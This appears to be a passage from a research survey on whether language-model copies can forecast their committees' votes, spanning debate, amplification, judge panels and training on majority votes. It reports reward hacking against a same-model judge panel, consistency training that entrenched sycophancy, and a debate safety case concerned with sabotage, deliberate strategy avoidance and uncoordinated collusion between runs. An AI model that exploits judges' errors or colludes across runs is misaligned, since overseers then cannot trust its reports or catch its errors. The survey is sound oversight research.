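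Neither side tested whether a copy can predict which word the group will choose. A researcher could tell a fresh copy the rules, the two words and the group size, and ask for its prediction. Llama's choice between "straight" and "gay" would be a good test, because a copy that only reported its own preference would be wrong for every large group.

### Calculating the group from one copy

An overseer can measure how one copy responds to different situations and calculate from that what the group will do, as Flint and colleagues did. The copy itself doesn't need to know what the group will do. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested how much of the situation such a measurement has to include.

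They simulated networks of 1,000 copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, deciding whether to share a political post. A few randomly chosen copies shared it at the start. Whenever more of a copy's contacts had shared the post, they prompted that copy with the new count, such as "2 out of 10", and asked for a yes or no. A yes was final, and the process ended when no new copies shared the post.

Separately, Baumann and Starnini asked single copies the same question 200 times for each combination of number of contacts and number of sharers. When 2 of a copy's 10 contacts had shared a post, the copy shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the copy shared it between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. The fraction of contacts who shared is the same in both cases, so a model of the group that uses only that fraction will be wrong.

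The number of contacts who have shared a post also isn't enough to predict whether a copy will share it. Across the four posts, copies with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 6 or 7 of them had. Copies with 50 contacts needed about 9 to 15, and copies with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18.

The calculation also has to allow for repeated chances. If f(m, k) is the probability that a copy says yes when m of its k contacts have shared, the probability that it has shared by the time m of them have done so is

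F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Suppose the copy's chances of sharing are 5, 20 and 50 percent when there are one, two and three sharers. It refuses all three times with probability 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.38, so it has a 62 percent chance of sharing by the third time.

Baumann and Starnini predict the network's behaviour from a single copy's by finding a consistent value of q, the probability that a contact ends up sharing. Any value of q implies how many of a copy's contacts will share, and therefore how likely that copy is to share. They start from zero and repeat the calculation until the two probabilities match, which gives the final size of the spread. This is like finding a published forecast that comes true, except that nobody shows the copies the forecast.

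These predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the number of initial sharers needed for a post to reach most of the network. The copies spread two of the posts slightly more easily than predicted.

Predictions that averaged over the number of contacts did much worse. Their errors were largest on a network where most copies had three to five contacts and a few had more than 100. On that network, they missed the share of copies reached by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points, depending on the post. They implied that almost any number of initial sharers would set off a large cascade, but a large cascade actually required about 6 to 15 percent of the copies to share the post at the start.

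The errors didn't always go in the same direction. On a sparse network, averaging underestimated the spread of a post about gun rights by up to 50 points. A copy with three contacts, one of whom had shared the post, shared it 82 percent of the time, while the averaged curve predicted 45 percent. An overseer therefore can't fix the predictions with a single correction.

Averaging causes no error if all copies have the same number of contacts, as in a committee where everyone reads everyone. One response curve would then be enough, but the overseer would have to measure it at the committee's actual size. Responses from copies with 155 contacts gave poor predictions even for networks where every copy had the same, smaller number of contacts.

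The simple setup helps explain why the prediction matched the simulation well. Each copy saw only the post and two numbers, remembered nothing, and answered independently, so recording its response to those numbers captured everything that could affect it, apart from chance. Predicting copies that read one another's arguments or remember earlier rounds would require far more measurements. Baumann and Starnini also used only one small model, one prompt and four posts.

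Measurement also required many queries, about two million for each post. A single run on the network with the most uneven contacts needs at most about 6,000, apart from repeats after unclear replies, so the same number of queries would have been enough for more than 300 real runs. The method saves effort only if an overseer wants forecasts for many networks or starting conditions.

### From the next step to the final outcome

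When copies exchange written arguments, nobody can measure every possible situation, so researchers fit a statistical model to recorded discussions and use it to predict new ones. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Physics of Agents* with about 10,000 groups, most with 32 members. The members of each group ran on the same language model but had different personas or expertise, so they were not identical copies. They discussed two-option mathematics questions or political statements for eight rounds, and the prompt marked each contact as friendly or unfriendly.

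The fitted model uses a member's own leaning and its contacts' current opinions to estimate the probability that the member will say yes, with separate weights for friendly and unfriendly contacts. El and colleagues scored the model by averaging its accuracy on changes to yes, changes to no, unchanged yes and unchanged no. Always predicting no change scores 50 percent.

The fitted model scored between 75 and 86 percent when predicting the next round from the current opinions, depending on the language model and type of question. It scored between 61 and 77 percent when predicting all later rounds from the opening opinions alone. For Llama on new mathematics questions, the longer forecast scored 60.8 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for assuming that no opinion would ever change.

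El and colleagues got similar results from mixed groups of 64 members, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The fitted model scored 80 to 82 percent when forecasting the next round and 67 to 70 percent when forecasting from the opening opinions. The drop over longer forecasts is therefore not limited to small, older models.

Chance accounts for some of the drop. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same personas, question and contacts, and the runs often ended differently. So they also tested whether the fitted model predicted the share of groups with each outcome, such as keeping or reversing their opening majority. Its predicted shares were off by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics. But a forecast can get the shares right without identifying which groups will reverse.

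Small errors can also build up, because each predicted round becomes the input for the next. In a hypothetical example, a group stays at 52 percent yes for eight rounds, but a fitted model slightly exaggerates conformity, multiplying the odds of yes by 1.2 every round. Its first prediction is less than 5 points too high, but its eighth is 82 percent, which is 30 points too high.

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) tested whether simpler models that predict the next step better also predict the group better. Itkin used 9,455 of the discussions that El and colleagues had published and varied how much information the models received. Adding the contacts' opinions improved next-step predictions in all 16 settings, but on new questions it reduced the error in the predicted yes share by only about 1.6 points on average. Adding opinions from earlier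 rounds improved next-step predictions in 15 of the 16 settings but did not clearly improve group forecasts.

In one setting, better next-step predictions came with much worse group forecasts. The table shows results for Llama on political statements, using questions and a pattern of contacts that were both new to the fitted models. *Log loss* measures the error in next-step probabilities, so lower is better.

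| Information available to the fitted model | Next-step log loss | Average error in the group's yes share |
|---|---|---|
| The member's own opinions and the round number | 0.224 | 9 points |
| The same, plus the group's average opinion | 0.183 | 21 points |
| The same, plus the contacts' opinions | 0.145 | 27 points |

This case isn't typical, because Itkin chose it afterwards for its clear reversal. But it shows that an overseer can't choose a forecasting method by next-step accuracy alone.

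Itkin's later experiments suggest that such reversals are hard to establish. In one, information about earlier rounds seemed to make group forecasts worse for Gemma and better for Qwen. A new test on 24 other statements didn't confirm this contrast for forecasts made from the opening opinions. For Qwen, information about earlier rounds improved forecasts once the fitted model was given three real rounds of discussion. Even then, a simple two-state model fitted to those three rounds did better than one that used the network of contacts.

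## Can a model be trained to forecast its own committee?

Researchers made the group forecasts in the last section by fitting separate statistical models. Developers could instead train the language model itself on what its committees conclude. An early proposal for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, depended on something similar.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, a way to train models on tasks too large for one person to do or judge. A person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the person might ask separately about costs, likely ridership and risks.

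Training consists of four processes that run in parallel:

1. A person answers a sample of questions with help from copies of the current model, and the software records each subquestion and how the person combines the replies.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person.
3. The imitator takes the person's place and, with copies of the main model, answers many more questions.
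4. The main model learns to give the group's answers directly.

At first the copies' replies are useless, so the group can answer only what the person could answer alone. Once the model has learned those answers, the person can build on them to answer slightly harder questions, and the model then learns those answers too. Because the group improves whenever the model does, the answers the model learns from keep changing.

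The method assumes that a group of copies can do at least slightly better than one copy, and that one copy can learn to predict the group's answer without repeating the group's work.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five puzzles, using a hand-written program in place of the person. In one puzzle, a rule moves each of up to 64 items to a new position, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after many moves. To find its position after 16 moves, the program asks where it is after 8, then where 8 more would take it from there. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. The program had to split only 6,000 to 24,000 questions per puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. A single copy was always less accurate than the group it was learning from.

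A model can learn to predict what a group of its copies will conclude, at least on puzzles with exact answers and a known way to split them into subquestions. But the copies in these groups answer different subquestions, so together they can work out something that none of them could alone. In a plain vote, every copy answers the same question, and the committee only counts the answers.

### The answer or the vote share

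Suppose copies of a model say yes to a question 60 percent of the time, so that yes wins in about 85 percent of committees of 25. If a developer trains the model to give the committee's answer, about 85 percent of the training examples will say yes. A model that matches them exactly will say yes 85 percent of the time, so the training also changes how the model votes. Its single answer will agree with a new committee of the original copies 74 percent of the time, up from 57 percent before training.

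The developer could instead train the model to report the vote share, using a label such as "60 percent yes". In principle, the model could learn this without changing its answers. Unlike the winning answer alone, this label also shows that the committee was divided.

### Learning to report the spread

In *Dist²ill*, Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2026) trained models on vote shares, a method they call *distributional distillation*. For each training question, they sampled many chains of reasoning from the model and counted the final answers. The model then learned to list the most common answers in a single reply, each with a chain of reasoning that led to it, followed by an entry for all other answers. A small added network learned to give each entry a probability close to its vote share.

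They tested the method on two sizes of Qwen3 with its thinking mode turned off. The table shows calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between the probability given to the top answer and how often that answer was right.

| Method | MATH-500, 4B model | MATH-500, 8B model | AIME, 4B model | AIME, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer, treated as certain | 16.4 | 15.4 | 83.3 | 76.8 |
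| Untrained model asked for several answers with probabilities | 39.9 | 20.2 | 87.5 | 74.0 |
| Trained model, one reply | 9.0 | 8.1 | 40.2 | 28.1 |
| Vote shares from 3 samples | 9.6 | 9.5 | 43.5 | 34.1 |
| Vote shares from 100 samples | 3.2 | 4.3 | 19.5 | 11.9 |

One reply from the trained model was slightly better calibrated than three real samples, and with the 4B model on MATH-500 it took about half as many tokens. But its error was still two to three times that of 100 samples, which suggests that the model had learned the vote shares only roughly. The model also became less accurate. A single answer from the 4B model was right on 83.6 percent of MATH-500 problems before training, but after training at least one of three listed answers was right on only 79.8 percent.

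These scores compare the probabilities with correctness, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasting votes. In mathematics, vote shares track correctness fairly well. Zhao and colleagues found that, with enough samples, the vote shares of most of the eight models they tested had a calibration error below 10 points. But a perfect forecast of the vote would have been badly calibrated against correctness on the science questions where Ding found GPT-4.1's copies agreeing on wrong answers.

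Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions to match a teacher, which was an average over models with slightly different weights. Because their weights differ, these models are not copies in the sense used here. The trained model was about as well calibrated in one pass as the teacher was with ten samples.

An overseer could use a forecast of this kind to decide how many copies to run. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) trains models without labelled data to estimate their confidence in one pass, and uses the estimate to decide when to stop sampling.

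### A failed attempt and a partial rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a preregistered study, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on ten of its own samples. The training data came from 2,000 trivia questions. The label was 95 percent if all ten samples were right and 5 percent if none were, with steps in between. Because the labels measured correctness rather than agreement, ten copies that gave the same wrong answer would produce a label of 5 percent.

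Nearly all the labels were at the extremes. All ten samples were right on 48 percent of the questions and all ten were wrong on 36 percent. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli had planned to keep only questions whose most common answer was right. This filter removed every question that the model always got wrong. Of the 1,107 that remained, 963 were labeled 95 percent, so the model could do well in training by always stating high confidence.

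On 1,000 new questions, the trained model stated near-maximum confidence 98.4 percent of the time, up from 97.7 percent before training. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent. Under the registered rules, this result ended the study.

Cacioli then trained the original model again on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. Training with labels shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the model had learned something from the real labels. But it gave only two values. It was right 22 percent of the time when it gave 5 percent and 77 percent of the time when it gave 95 percent. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 points. Cacioli made this change after seeing the first result and used one model and one random seed, so the improvement needs replication.

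Cacioli estimates that the model's stated confidence preserved about three quarters of the signal from counting the correct answers among ten samples, which had an AUROC of 0.999. The comparison is unfair because that count requires the answer key. An overseer who doesn't know the answer can count only how many samples agree.

Only 15 percent of the questions had a mix of right and wrong samples, so the model also got little practice with divided committees, where a self-forecast would be most useful. More varied training may not be enough. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning on questions from about 100 datasets, and it hardly improved forecasts of this kind.

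### Learning from discussions

Developers can also train a model on how discussions among its copies end. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* describes a method called MACA, in which three copies discuss a question and revise their answers once. The model then learns to prefer the responses that ended in the majority over those that ended in the minority, without an answer key. The experiments used four models with 2 to 8 billion weights and 1,500 training questions from each of three mathematics benchmarks. For the largest model, Llama-8B, the best-performing version gave these accuracies, in percent:

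| | MATH | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, before training | 22.9 | 57.9 | 29.7 |
| Three copies after discussion, before training | 32.8 | 74.0 | 44.6 |
| One copy, after training | 46.0 | 77.4 | 51.2 |
| Three copies after discussion, after training | 59.7 | 81.9 | 69.3 |

A single trained copy was more accurate than the original group. If it had only learned to forecast that group perfectly, it would have matched the group's score, so the training must have taught it something else as well. Part of this was learning to finish within the 256-token limit on replies. Untrained models often gave no readable answer, and the smallest was right on only 5 percent of MathQA questions, where guessing among the five options would give 20 percent. The gains persisted in tests without the limit, so brevity doesn't explain all of them.

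Discussion also seems to provide better training examples than a plain vote. With the same type of preference training, all four models did better on both benchmarks when they learned from discussions than when they learned from first-round votes. On MATH, training on discussions raised a single copy's score by 6.9 to 17.1 points, with the largest gain for Llama-8B, the largest model. Training on first-round votes raised it by 0.1 to 3.7 points. However, the models trained on discussions also read their peers' responses during training, so the better labels may not be the only cause.

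Training also made the groups more predictable. Copies of the smallest model ended their discussions of GSM8K problems in unanimous agreement 43.4 percent of the time, up from 13.4 percent before training.

### The moving target

When a model learns to give its committee's answer, the next committee consists of copies of the changed model. In the earlier example, copies say yes about 85 percent of the time after one round of training, and a committee of 25 such copies reaches a yes majority more than 99.9 percent of the time. This happens whether yes is true or false. If no is correct, a single copy's chance of being right falls from 40 percent to 15 percent after the first round and to almost zero after the second.

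This *sharpening* helps on questions where the right answer is already the most common one. Suppose copies are right 60 percent of the time on 80 of 100 yes/no questions and 40 percent of the time on the other 20. A single copy's average accuracy is 56 percent at first, 71 percent after one round of training and 80 percent after two. The committee's accuracy starts at 71 percent and also stops at 80, because by then every copy gets the other 20 questions wrong.

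In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) observed much the same pattern in practice. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own majority votes for 20 steps and tested it on MATH-500. The accuracy of a single answer rose by 23.7 points, but the accuracy of a vote among 64 copies rose by only 2.6. Training on correct answers instead raised the vote's accuracy by 9.9 points.

But the model also corrected some of its committee's errors, which sharpening alone cannot do. Of 66 hard test problems that the original majority got wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as resampling alone would be expected to change. The model had not trained on these problems, so it must have learned something from other questions that carried over.

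Wilson and colleagues explain this result by arguing that, across a batch of questions, correct labels tend to push the shared weights in a common direction, while wrong labels push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. To test this, they corrupted correct labels in two ways and measured how well the resulting update aligned with the update from the original labels, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping 20 percent of the labels at random left the alignment at about 1, but flipping the same share according to response length cut it to 0.29. Training on votes can therefore correct isolated mistakes, but not a misconception that affects many questions in the same way.

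Results are worse when a model trains repeatedly on the same small set of questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while three models trained this way. The models got worse on 21.6 percent of the problems and newly learned to solve 0.7 percent. Most of the damage was in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, which got worse on 53.8 percent of MATH-500 problems even as its average accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8 percent. The models rarely recovered once a wrong majority had formed.

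In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), a model was trained on 32 problems. Its majority answer was initially wrong on almost all of them, and training reinforced those errors, but the model still scored higher on two other mathematics tests.

Sharpening can also affect behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to misbehave, then used seven methods to make them more self-consistent. This generally reduced cheating on tasks but increased sycophancy, in this case agreeing with a user's wrong answer. None of the seven methods was a plain majority vote, so the result applies to committees only by analogy.

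### Which answer wins, and when forecasts expire

Training usually takes many small steps. At each step, the model answers a question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the majority. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that the answer leading at the start can still lose. By chance, a few samples can put the runner-up ahead, and the rewards then widen its lead. The researchers treated a question as decided once one answer reached 95 percent probability. Among the 1,792 decided questions that they kept training on, no other answer took over.

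In the simplest version of their theory, the runner-up's chance of winning is

P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > g / (s√η))

Here Z is a standard normal variable, g is the leader's initial advantage in log-odds, η is the size of a training step and s measures the noise in the votes. Smaller steps make an upset less likely. In a real model, changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of the others, because they all depend on the same weights. Hwang and colleagues measured these connections before training and used them to simulate how the probabilities would change.

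The simulation was tested on three small models that answered ten-option questions with a single letter. Its forecasts of whether the initially leading answer would win had Brier scores of 0.12 to 0.16, which were 0.06 to 0.08 better than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. The forecasts came from outside the models and required access to their weights. They also depended on which questions a model trained on together. In sets of 64 questions, the initial leader won 68 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 83 percent if each question had been trained alone.

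Retraining also makes old forecasts wrong. If the model in the earlier example had learned to report 60 percent yes, its forecast would be 25 points too low after one round of training on committee answers and 40 points too low after two. Training the model only to forecast may not avoid this. Gemma's accuracy fell when it learned to state its confidence, and Blandfort and Pawar's models also changed their behaviour as they learned to predict it.

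Keeping the committee fixed would keep the forecasts valid, but the model would learn less from it. Wilson and colleagues labelled the trained model's responses with the original model's majority answers, which were almost as accurate as the current model's. These labels delivered only 63 percent of the useful part of the update, compared with 98 percent for labels from the current model. Christiano and colleagues compromised by running the helpers on an average of recent weights, so the target moved more slowly.

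A model's forecasts can also become more accurate simply because its committee becomes easier to predict. So an overseer would need to compare the forecasts' accuracy with that of asking the trained model the question once. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B trained on its own majority votes on science questions until it gave the final answer 0 whatever the problem. In one case its reasoning correctly found that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but it still answered 0. All the copies agreed, so the model received the full reward.

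## What do forecast failures mean for oversight?

The model that learned to answer 0 to every problem became very easy to forecast, but a committee of its copies would have caught none of its mistakes. Whether poor self-forecasts matter to an overseer depends on what the committee is for. None of the experiments below used a copy's forecast of its committee for oversight, so any conclusions drawn from them about self-forecasts are inferences.

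### Agreement as a warning signal

The simplest scheme runs several copies and treats disagreement as a sign of trouble. It needs no self-forecast, because the overseer counts real answers. A forecast could make these runs unnecessary, but only if it identified the questions on which the copies disagree. Models have done badly at this. When Kirchhof and colleagues asked models to describe their own answers without sampling, the models often listed alternatives that their copies never gave.

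Copies can also agree on a wrong conclusion, and a perfect forecast would predict that same wrong conclusion. Chang and Chang (2026) argue in *TRACE* that a model's samples all come from closely related distributions, so their agreement may reflect the model's habits rather than the world. They don't test this with an experiment, but it fits Ding's finding that copies of GPT-4.1 often agreed on wrong answers.

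### Panels of same-model judges

Developers also use language models to judge other models' work, and sometimes sample the same judge several times. An overseer would need the judge to forecast what those samples would conclude together only if they wanted to use one sample in place of them all.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a panel of this kind at Google DeepMind to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The reward was the share of votes in the solution's favour, so six votes out of eight earned 0.75.

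Averaging eight votes from copies of the same judge reduces noise, but it doesn't remove mistakes the judge makes every time. The model in training learned to exploit those mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is called *reward hacking*. The model never stated a forecast, but training favoured whatever the panel would accept, which is a practical form of forecasting. More copies of the judge would make the panel's verdicts more consistent, so they would probably be no harder to exploit.

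In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much independent evidence panels of judges provide. They counted effective voters the same way Batra and colleagues did for groups of three. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the count is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The comparison closest to using copies involved two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second judge raised the panel's effective count by just 0.11.

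More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a nine-judge panel was equivalent to 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

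These figures measure independence, not accuracy. The three leading judges were 93.3 percent accurate by majority vote, while a mixed panel of eleven, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, was 91.5 percent accurate.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train models on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two copies of a model see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which copy said the most true and useful things. The copies choose their own answers, so both may defend the same one. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

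"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters argue about where to go on holiday, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for either place is a huge tree of arguments and replies, but the judge sees only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose their best arguments, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which moves were best.

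Debate depends on prediction in three ways. First, a debater has to predict the replies to choose its best argument. Second, a debate ends when one side resigns because it believes it can't change the judge's mind, so it has to predict the judge. The debaters tested by Prasad and Nguyen became more confident with every speech, so they would probably resign too rarely. Third, after training, the developer can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer. This works only if the model has learned to open with answers that would survive a debate, so the opening answer is in effect a forecast of the verdict.

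Irving and colleagues tested the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them. But the players ran 10,000 simulated continuations before each move and scored them with the judge itself, which gave them far better foresight than a language model has in a debate about policy.

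*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) says that the original theory of debate assumed an honest debater could simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. The paper's protocols need only a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly with the size of the problem.

### Debate with probabilities

In what researchers call the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a debater can know that an argument is false and still be unable to find the flaw. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. A dishonest debater says it is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which.

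*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between a *prover*, which splits its claim into subclaims, and an *estimator*, which only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. If it says "too low", its reward is proportional to the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) minus the stated probability. If it says "too high", the sign is reversed. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Human judgement determines the outcome only in the last round. In earlier rounds, the estimator's new probabilities serve as the outcome, so the prover earns its reward by exposing inconsistencies in the estimator's probabilities.

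Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, neither debater can identify it, and the estimator gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. A prover that picks a subclaim at random and challenges its estimate as too low gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so its average gain is zero. To gain on average, the prover must predict the estimator's errors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation than the prover and whose errors the prover can hardly exploit on average. An honest prover can still earn a reward if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, if two thirds of studies favour a drug, the claim that most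 studies favour it is stable with ρ = 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability in a July 2026 revision, after three of them found an error in the main theorem.

Neither debater has to predict the verdict. The estimator must assign well-calibrated probabilities to subclaims, and the protocol is safe because the prover cannot predict the estimator's errors. But the proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the correct answers, so ordinary training would have to produce it some other way. The bound on its size also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

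### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
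2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The setting can tolerate the few errors that remain.

The second claim assumes that good debaters anticipate how a debate would go and choose the best path through it. The first claim could fail if a model deliberately avoids some strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues suggest ways to rule this out, including training a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. They don't yet know how to get reliable evidence of this kind, and they say the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

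The sketch also relies on repetition. Before anyone uses the agent's research paper, a checking version of the model debates it n times, and the paper has to pass every time. Suppose a false paper has a 20 percent chance of passing each debate. If the results are independent, only 0.03 percent of false papers pass five debates. But if one false paper in five has a flaw that the debaters or the judge always miss, and the rest always fail, the pass rate is 20 percent whether there is one debate or five.

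Better self-forecasts could make the agent more dangerous. The sketch assumes that separate runs of the agent can't combine their errors into one act of sabotage. Buhl and colleagues note a possible exception, since runs might coordinate without exchanging messages because they come from the same system. Copies would find this easier if they could forecast one another. Copies that forecast poorly might still coordinate, since the models in Aharon and colleagues' coordination games matched mostly through shared habits.

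### Debate without foresight, and weaker judges

Debate can help even when the debaters aren't asked to predict the verdict. In a second version of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues also trained the model to play a critic that attacked its solutions before the judge voted. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak instead of falling. The experiment covered only mathematics.

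The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. In early runs with no word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Those verdicts were easy to forecast but gave no information about the solutions. Limits of up to 150 words fixed the problem but also kept some useful explanations short.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, prove that competitive debate does not guarantee any improvement. The debaters can settle into sending messages that carry no information about the answer, and an ideal judge then decides as it would have without them. In that case, a forecaster who knew the judge's starting opinion would also know the verdict. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that debate helps when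 the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The table shows the percentage who chose correctly.

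| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The result for people is less certain than its significance suggests. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 did afterward, but a group guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9 percent of the time. Since the group started below 50 percent, fresh guesses alone would have raised its score. The AI judges mostly knew the answers already, so debate could do little to help them, and it sometimes misled them. An overseer therefore can't assume that reading a debate will make an AI judge more accurate.

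Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three and seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. After a debate, a simple vote was right 53.8 percent of the time with three copies and 56.3 percent with seven, a difference that could be chance. But the prompts gave some copies a true belief and others a false one, and half the panels had a majority with the false belief. If every copy had kept the belief it was given, the vote would have been right 50 percent of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence about panels whose copies all get the same neutral prompt.

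### An argument with two sides

Committees of copies are arguably a weak safeguard whether or not self-forecasts work. If a copy can forecast what its committee will conclude, the committee mainly removes sampling noise and adds little independent evidence. If it can't, tests of one copy don't establish how the group will behave, and its forecast can't replace running the committee.

A copy that knows that 60 percent of its copies will say yes already has the committee's likely answer. The committee may still be right, as it usually was on MATH problems, and its votes there would have been just as accurate if a copy had forecast them perfectly. Copies add little evidence because they share weights and therefore errors, whether or not any of them can forecast the vote. In iterated amplification, the groups became predictable because the model had learned from work the groups actually did.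 An overseer who has no reason to trust a copy's forecast still learns something from the real vote.

The second half is most convincing for discussions, since groups sometimes settle on answers that no single copy favours. It is much weaker for votes, because running one copy many times on the same prompt is the same as running a committee. Repeated tests of one copy therefore show how the committee will vote.

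A missed forecast also doesn't prove that the group behaves differently from its members, because chance can decide a close vote. An outsider may be able to forecast a group even when a copy can't. Flint and colleagues did so by recording one copy's responses to every possible memory.

Most models probably fall between the two cases. They can forecast the vote when nearly all their copies agree, because they only need to report their own answer, but not when the copies are divided. The overseer therefore has to run the committee to learn its vote on questions that divide the copies, while on questions where they agree, the committee adds little and may repeat a shared mistake.

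### When is it worth running 25 copies?

Suppose an overseer needs a yes/no answer, and one copy has forecast which answer a committee of 25 copies would choose. The overseer can accept the forecast or run the committee. Let h be the fraction of such forecasts that are correct, L the loss from a wrong answer, and C the cost of the 25 runs.

Running the committee makes no difference when the forecast is right about the vote. When the forecast is wrong, running the committee changes the overseer's answer, but not always for the better. If the committee is right in a fraction a of those cases, the overseer should run it when

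(1 − h) × (2a − 1) × L > C

The factor 2a − 1 is the share of changes that correct a mistake minus the share that introduce one.

Suppose the forecast's hit rate is 90 percent, the committee's 25 runs cost 10 cents each, or $2.50 in total, and a wrong answer costs $100. If the committee is right in 70 percent of the cases that the forecast missed, running it saves an average of 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3) × $100, or $4, which is more than it costs. At 60 percent it saves only $2, which is less than it costs, and at 50 percent it saves nothing. An overseer who assumed that every missed forecast was a wrong answer would expect to save $10 and would run the committee too often. To decide when to run it, the overseer needs to know both the hit rate and how often the committee is right when the forecast misses. Measuring the second takes a set of questions with known answers.

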